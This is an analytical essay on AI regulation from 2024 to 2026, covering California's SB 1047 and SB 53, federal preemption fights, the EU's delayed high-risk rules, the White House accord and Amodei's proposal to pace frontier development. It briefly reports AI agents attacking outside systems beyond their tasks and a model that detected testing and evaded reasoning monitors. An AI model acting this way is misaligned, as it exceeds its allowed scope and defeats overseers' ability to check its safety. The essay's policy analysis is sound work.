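Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) wrote that it might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He agreed that California had to act before a catastrophe, but wanted it to do so "without unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

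So AI's promise does appear in Newsom's decision to veto the bill, which meant no new rule. But his main complaint was that the bill regulated the wrong models, and someone who expected only modest benefits from AI could agree. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Any governor would think about their taxes and jobs, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi was among the bill's opponents. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

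### What survived in SB 53

Newsom had already recruited experts to help the state design something better, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They recommended making companies disclose more about their safety work, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

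| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write one and take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Publish one and follow it |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | The developer may not release it | No rule |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
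| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so SB 53's $1 million fine is unlikely to deter companies. The law depends more on embarrassment, since a company that ignores its published plan is now publicly breaking the law.

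OpenAI asked Newsom to avoid duplicating federal safety work and pointed to the jobs and tax revenue that AI was bringing to the state. Anthropic supported SB 53. The promised benefits were at least as large as in 2024, so they can't explain why the 2024 bill failed and SB 53 became law. SB 53 required much less of companies, and most of the leading ones already published the kind of framework it called for.

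There is a good argument for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": a government may lock in useless rules if it acts early or leave people unprotected if it waits. SB 53 requires companies to produce some of the missing evidence, but they still decide how much risk is too much. In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. New York and Illinois adopted similar laws over the same period. Amodei had thought disclosure was the right approach while the dangers were unclear, but he now wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

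### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that disliked state rules also asked the federal government to override them. In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 replies. In its submission, OpenAI repeated Altman's promise of a leap in prosperity, but mainly warned that China could overtake the United States. It asked for relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government, and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and American developers could not. Google also wanted a single national policy.

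Anthropic's submission also cited competition with China, but to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models. So this competition does not by itself favour lighter regulation. Companies also cited it to ask for things that have little to do with safety, such as a copyright exemption.

The submissions often combined growth and competition, which are different reasons for speed. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China should worry only about relative speed, and could accept a treaty that slowed both countries equally. The same treaty should worry someone who wants cures, because slowing research anywhere could delay them. When a submission makes both arguments, it is hard to tell which rules the sender would accept.

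Promised cures do appear in proposals about medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he worried less about the dangers of AI-discovered drugs than about regulators slowing them down. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems. He wanted agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or new laboratory measures in place of waiting to see whether patients live longer. It is sensible to set the standard before the method exists, because nobody yet has a product to defend. But Elevidys also reached patients on the basis of a laboratory measure, and the speed of AI drug discovery is little evidence of how often such measures will mislead.

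In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many Republicans wanted their states to be able to protect children and artists, and the promise of growth did not change their minds. President Trump tried again that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

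The next attempt to preempt state AI laws was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

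A single national rule has advantages, because a company can't train 50 versions of a model for 50 states and small firms find it hardest to keep track of conflicting laws. But the value of the exchange depends on how strong the national rule is. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group, told a reporter that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing. Industry groups, labour and civil society all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

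In July, Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and uniform national standards. He said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

### Campaign money

The companies and their investors also spent money on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group backed by more than $100 million. It favoured light national rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Meta set up separate groups for state elections. Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

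Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The result therefore doesn't prove that voters rejected the industry's promises. Money can still influence legislators, because the threat of an attack advertisement may be enough.

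### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with most of the duties due to begin later. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and require developers to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the dates, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, describes:

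| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment came into force on July 27, six days before companies would have had to comply with the first set of rules.

The case for delay began with Europe's weak growth. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because of complicated rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission said its wider package of digital changes could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, a much smaller and more easily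 checked claim than a several-fold rise in growth.

The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. This reason doesn't depend on AI's benefits, but it doesn't explain why the Commission couldn't have kept the original dates for the duties that needed no standards. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package as an attack on digital rights.

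The amendment that postponed duties under the Act also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. Nobody promised much economic growth from these tools, and their victims were easy to identify. By contrast, the postponed duties would protect people who may never learn that a faulty system turned down their job application.

### The White House accord

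American officials worried more about regulation than about AI until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security. Trump was less consistent. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press, but announced a safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI on September 29.

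Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI CEOs signed as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The one-page accord called for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and Trump described it as "morally binding". It followed a series of safety failures in which OpenAI's models hacked outside systems. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and supported building data centres quickly despite local objections (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive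 order and industry accord*, 2026).

The promise of a large benefit seems to have led a government to accept weaker rules here, because Trump cited that benefit as a reason for restraint in regulating while responding to a known danger. Rivalry with China explains this equally well, since Trump also treated American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

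The government then became more demanding. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies agreed to deadlines. By the end of the month each was to have a team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31 each was to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

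Trump said in early November that "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His view of AI's benefits hardly changed that autumn, but the evidence of danger did, and the elections changed which party would control Congress.

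### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier AI that legislators had by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
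| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |
| Distinctive feature | Leaves most choices to companies | Licences for advanced models | Limits on how fast abilities grow |

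None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In 18 months the federal offer had gone from cancelling state rules without replacing them to adding federal rules on top. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's new version, though the two are still talking.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to be careful even where the government's standards are out of date. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, apart from emergency powers to halt a model. None of the bills is law, and any of them would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

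### Who gains from promises and warnings

Many critics of AI companies think that promises of AI's benefits lead to lighter rules, while some investors think that warnings of its dangers lead to rules that protect the largest companies. In an interview with his own firm, a16z, the investor Anjney Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to deal with regulation, while startups and academics do not.

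The best evidence for his view is that Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, since licensing can keep new competitors out. But when California proposed strict duties for expensive models the next year, OpenAI opposed them, and Google and Meta raised concerns too (ThePrint). This suggests the companies did not want the law as protection against startups. The coalition whose objections R Street published even complained that computing was getting cheaper so quickly that a competitor could train a similar model six months later "and be subject to no regulation at all". If so, the bill would have helped newcomers.

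SB 53 gives Midha's argument a little more support. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one required little change from it and made less careful rivals do the same. That helps Anthropic, but anyone who wanted safer AI would hope for the same result. Checking whether a rule exempts small companies helps distinguish the pursuit of a competitive advantage from the pursuit of safety, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties.

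Researchers have studied industry influence mostly by asking people about it or reading what companies publish. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 direct advocacy and 10 influence over academics. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, the reverse of Midha's complaint. Interviews like these show what well-informed people believe, but not how much lobbying changed any law.

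Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, read 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT appeared. Thirteen were enthusiastic, ten predicted catastrophe, and the rest were mixed or critical of both camps. The researchers found that writers often treated AI as something that acts by itself and arrives on its own schedule, which leaves voters little to decide. They chose the texts for their influence, so the sample doesn't represent the whole debate. They also didn't trace any of these ideas to a law.

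Promises seem to have had some effect on the negotiations, mostly through ordinary claims about jobs, investment and national strength. Legislators who heard those claims still voted 99 to 1 to keep state AI laws, and later proposed much stricter ones. Companies were more successful at getting governments to remove particular provisions, such as SB 1047's penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, than at persuading them to have no rules at all.

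Influence over experts may matter more as the rules become more technical. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report behind SB 53 and contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI. Both moves are public. Few people understand these models well enough to regulate them, so governments and companies will often want to hire the same people. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire by December 31 will have a more direct conflict of interest, because they will be judging the companies that pay them.

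## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

On September 12, 2026, seventeen days before he signed the White House accord, Dario Amodei asked every frontier AI company to slow down. He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within ten years. When regulators tightened the rules for nuclear power and gene therapy, the backers of those technologies were also losing hope and money, so it is hard to separate the effects of the rules from the effects of those losses. Amodei's proposal is a cleaner test of whether developers will take less risk while still expecting just as much benefit.

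### From an open letter to a resignation

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote in its central sentence that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to realize AI's potential (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much easier to agree to than an actual slowdown.

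That month OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents it was testing had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), every major lab had recently reported security incidents of some kind.

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company now considered its 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The pause was at least consistent with OpenAI's earlier promise to halt development at the "Critical" level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company also had to prepare for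 "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

Meanwhile, AI was speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7.

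On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which drew more than 24 million views. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that many executives toned down their fears when talking to the press. Other researchers at the leading companies then spoke up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

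### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon resigned. He wanted more caution for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He accepted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and thought every company should act as if what happened at OpenAI had happened to it.

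His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
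3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not slow development. But companies are unlikely to hold back unless they can check that their rivals are too, and evaluators could give them that assurance. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams that could see each other's skill sometimes became less careful. Evaluators would therefore do best to tell rivals about a company's precautions without revealing its progress.

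Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, not halting development. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not carry out coherent plans or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them for such dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have real faults that researchers can study. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability and spent that time on alignment.

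Bostrom's timing model supports part of this argument, since he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. But a pause allows more than experiments on models. A pause in 2023 could have given legislators time to write rules and companies time to improve their security, and Amodei now counts public debate among the benefits of going slower.

He argued for caution without lowering his promises. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036, the same years he gave in 2024 for the case where powerful AI arrived early. He also has personal reasons to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. As recently as January 2026, he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable".

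This change of mind may not amount to lower risk tolerance. Both of Amodei's reasons for caution concern a danger that had grown, and someone can respond to greater danger without becoming less willing to take risks. He also argues that a delay now would improve safety more than one in 2023 would have. The essay is good evidence that a developer can expect an enormous benefit and still respond to new danger, but weaker evidence that Amodei now accepts less danger than before.

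### Rivals and the White House respond

Rival companies agreed with Amodei the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, putting safety ahead of growth. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported support from the heads of OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, joined them.

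The agreement matters because these companies had often used each other as a reason to hurry, and that argument is much weaker if the main rivals all slow down together. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting the idea into practice would be harder.

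The White House gave a mixed response. President Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "hoax" two days after the essay appeared. The voluntary accord at the end of the month called for outside evaluators, much as Amodei's first step did, but it let companies choose their own pace.

### What had changed by December

Three months is a short time in which to judge an international plan. By early December the three steps stood as follows:

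| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies had endorsed the idea and Congress had three draft laws, but no binding limit existed |
| Global coordination | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

OpenAI made the most concrete changes to its own work. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described its new rules:

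- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers.
- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff prepare safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.
- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before release.

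These are real precautions, and some of them slow researchers down or inconvenience them. They also apply earlier than many older rules, which mostly took effect when a company was about to release a model. But a safety case depends on the judgment of the people who review it, and OpenAI can still change its own rules. The August and September pauses totaled about 25 days, and each followed a security failure, so they look more like responses to accidents than the start of a slower schedule.

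OpenAI has changed its position on regulation too. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047. It now says it wants mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do, and that it will work with other labs on common standards whether or not the government takes part. It has also backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on AI-enabled biological threats.

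In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and undergo audits.
3. They admit embedded evaluators.
4. The law sets a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human control.
5. The law paces frontier development more generally.

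The fourth and fifth principles go well beyond the disclosure rules that Anthropic supported in 2025. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals in Congress, already includes limits on how fast abilities grow. Amodei also wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

He rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it is a mistake to ask only whether the benefits are worth the risks. He is right that the risk is not fixed. But he also wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and nobody knows yet whether that is true of systems much more capable than today's. A reader who accepts that claim has less reason to ask how large a risk the cures would justify.

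The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic announced two versions of a new model on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI followed with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks (*The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026). The previous record was 169, and the increase was faster than the earlier trend.

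METR reported later that month that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, models that could do 27-hour tasks would be followed a year later by models that could do 270-hour ones. A year's delay would therefore help a great deal in keeping safety work ahead of AI's abilities.

These releases do not prove bad faith. Amodei had said that training and technical progress would continue, and the companies may have done much of the work on the November models before he published his first essay. OpenAI's new models also took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitoring is one of the main ways to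 check that a model is safe, so these results give little reason to think that precautions were catching up.

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development much, although the leading companies had said two months earlier that they wanted to slow down.

### Are the warnings marketing?

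Many people suspected that the companies did not mean what they said. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this suspicion: that companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, and that companies want rules only large, well-connected firms can satisfy. Alexander considers all three "clearly false".

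Alexander first points to researchers who have no AI company to promote, citing the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, explains that the respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Alexander notes that most were academics without a company affiliation. By his account, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

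People who worry about AI might be more likely to answer such a survey. Grace discusses this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the very similar 2023 survey. Her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as the whole group, so dedicated campaigners were probably not responsible for the result.

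Some bias may remain, since most of the people invited did not answer. Grace also describes the numbers as rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. This does not matter much for Alexander's purpose, because the survey is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the worry about extinction, even if researchers are bad at predicting it.

A researcher who fears AI might still prefer more safety funding to a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

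Second, Alexander argues that the people now giving warnings gave them before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection in *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

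Some people have also given up or risked money to say what they think. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, though it could have cost him $2 million. The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, believes everyone he knows who signed it was sincere. *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) suggests that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the warnings were honest. O'Callahan's word is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's lost shares, since he is vouching for people he knows.

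This is a convincing case that the fear is real, but commercial interests may also affect what companies propose. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down together would spare each of them some of the cost of keeping up, and could protect their position. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That condition is understandable, because a company that loses its customers also loses its influence. But it is a good reason for governments to set the limits instead of leaving the companies to negotiate them.

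Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticized the 2023 survey, reported critics' fears that a preoccupation with speculative disasters would distract from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. This could happen even if every warning were honest, because legislators and reporters have limited time. But fear of extinction was not among the main reasons the European Union postponed its rules on AI in hiring and lending. Some of the proposed measures, such as strong liability rules, would also protect people from ordinary faults.

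### Too little or too much

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and about letting states go further than federal law, but he thinks the plan asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race as well, and he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

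Amodei concedes part of this, accepting that being the leading company makes it easier to influence others but also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about how likely careful engineering is to work. If Mowshowitz is right, an extra year or two may only postpone a disaster.

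Mowshowitz also finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential. Doing so is practical, because people who want cures are more likely to accept a delay from someone who wants them too. But it also puts the expected payoff first in an argument about danger.

Other critics opposed any slowdown. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial, said that Amodei "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". Stronger objections are that a delay would postpone cures and might let China catch up.

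The objection about cures is easier to answer with numbers. A year's delay that led to 6 million deaths would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 8 million people on average. Amodei expects a much larger effect. He could be wrong, but opponents would have to argue that slower development makes almost no difference to safety.

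They can make that argument by pointing to China, because a slowdown would do little good if a less careful developer took the lead. Amodei wants to keep China behind with export controls on chips while seeking agreements with it, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Bostrom thought the leading developer was only a few months ahead. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead, so the plan needs either export controls that work very well or an agreement that China keeps. A shorter delay before releasing each model would depend much less on what China does.

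### What would count as a correction

Amodei and his rivals have not lowered their expectations of AI, so a correction would require them to become more careful and stay that way. Promises are weak evidence of such a change. Anthropic made a commitment in 2023 to pause but dropped it less than three years later, when competition increased.

Better evidence would be a company holding back a finished, profitable model because of a safety problem while a rival was selling something similar. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that does not meet this test because the company had a lead at the time. The embedded evaluators would also need to be free to publish findings that embarrass a company, and to keep their access afterwards.

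Dangerous abilities would also have to grow more slowly, or evidence about safety would have to improve fast enough to keep up with them. Amodei's definition of pacing allows either. The November benchmark results showed no slowdown, and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that monitoring was getting harder in some ways. A law that bound every frontier developer would make higher standards much more likely to last, because no company could drop them when a rival did.
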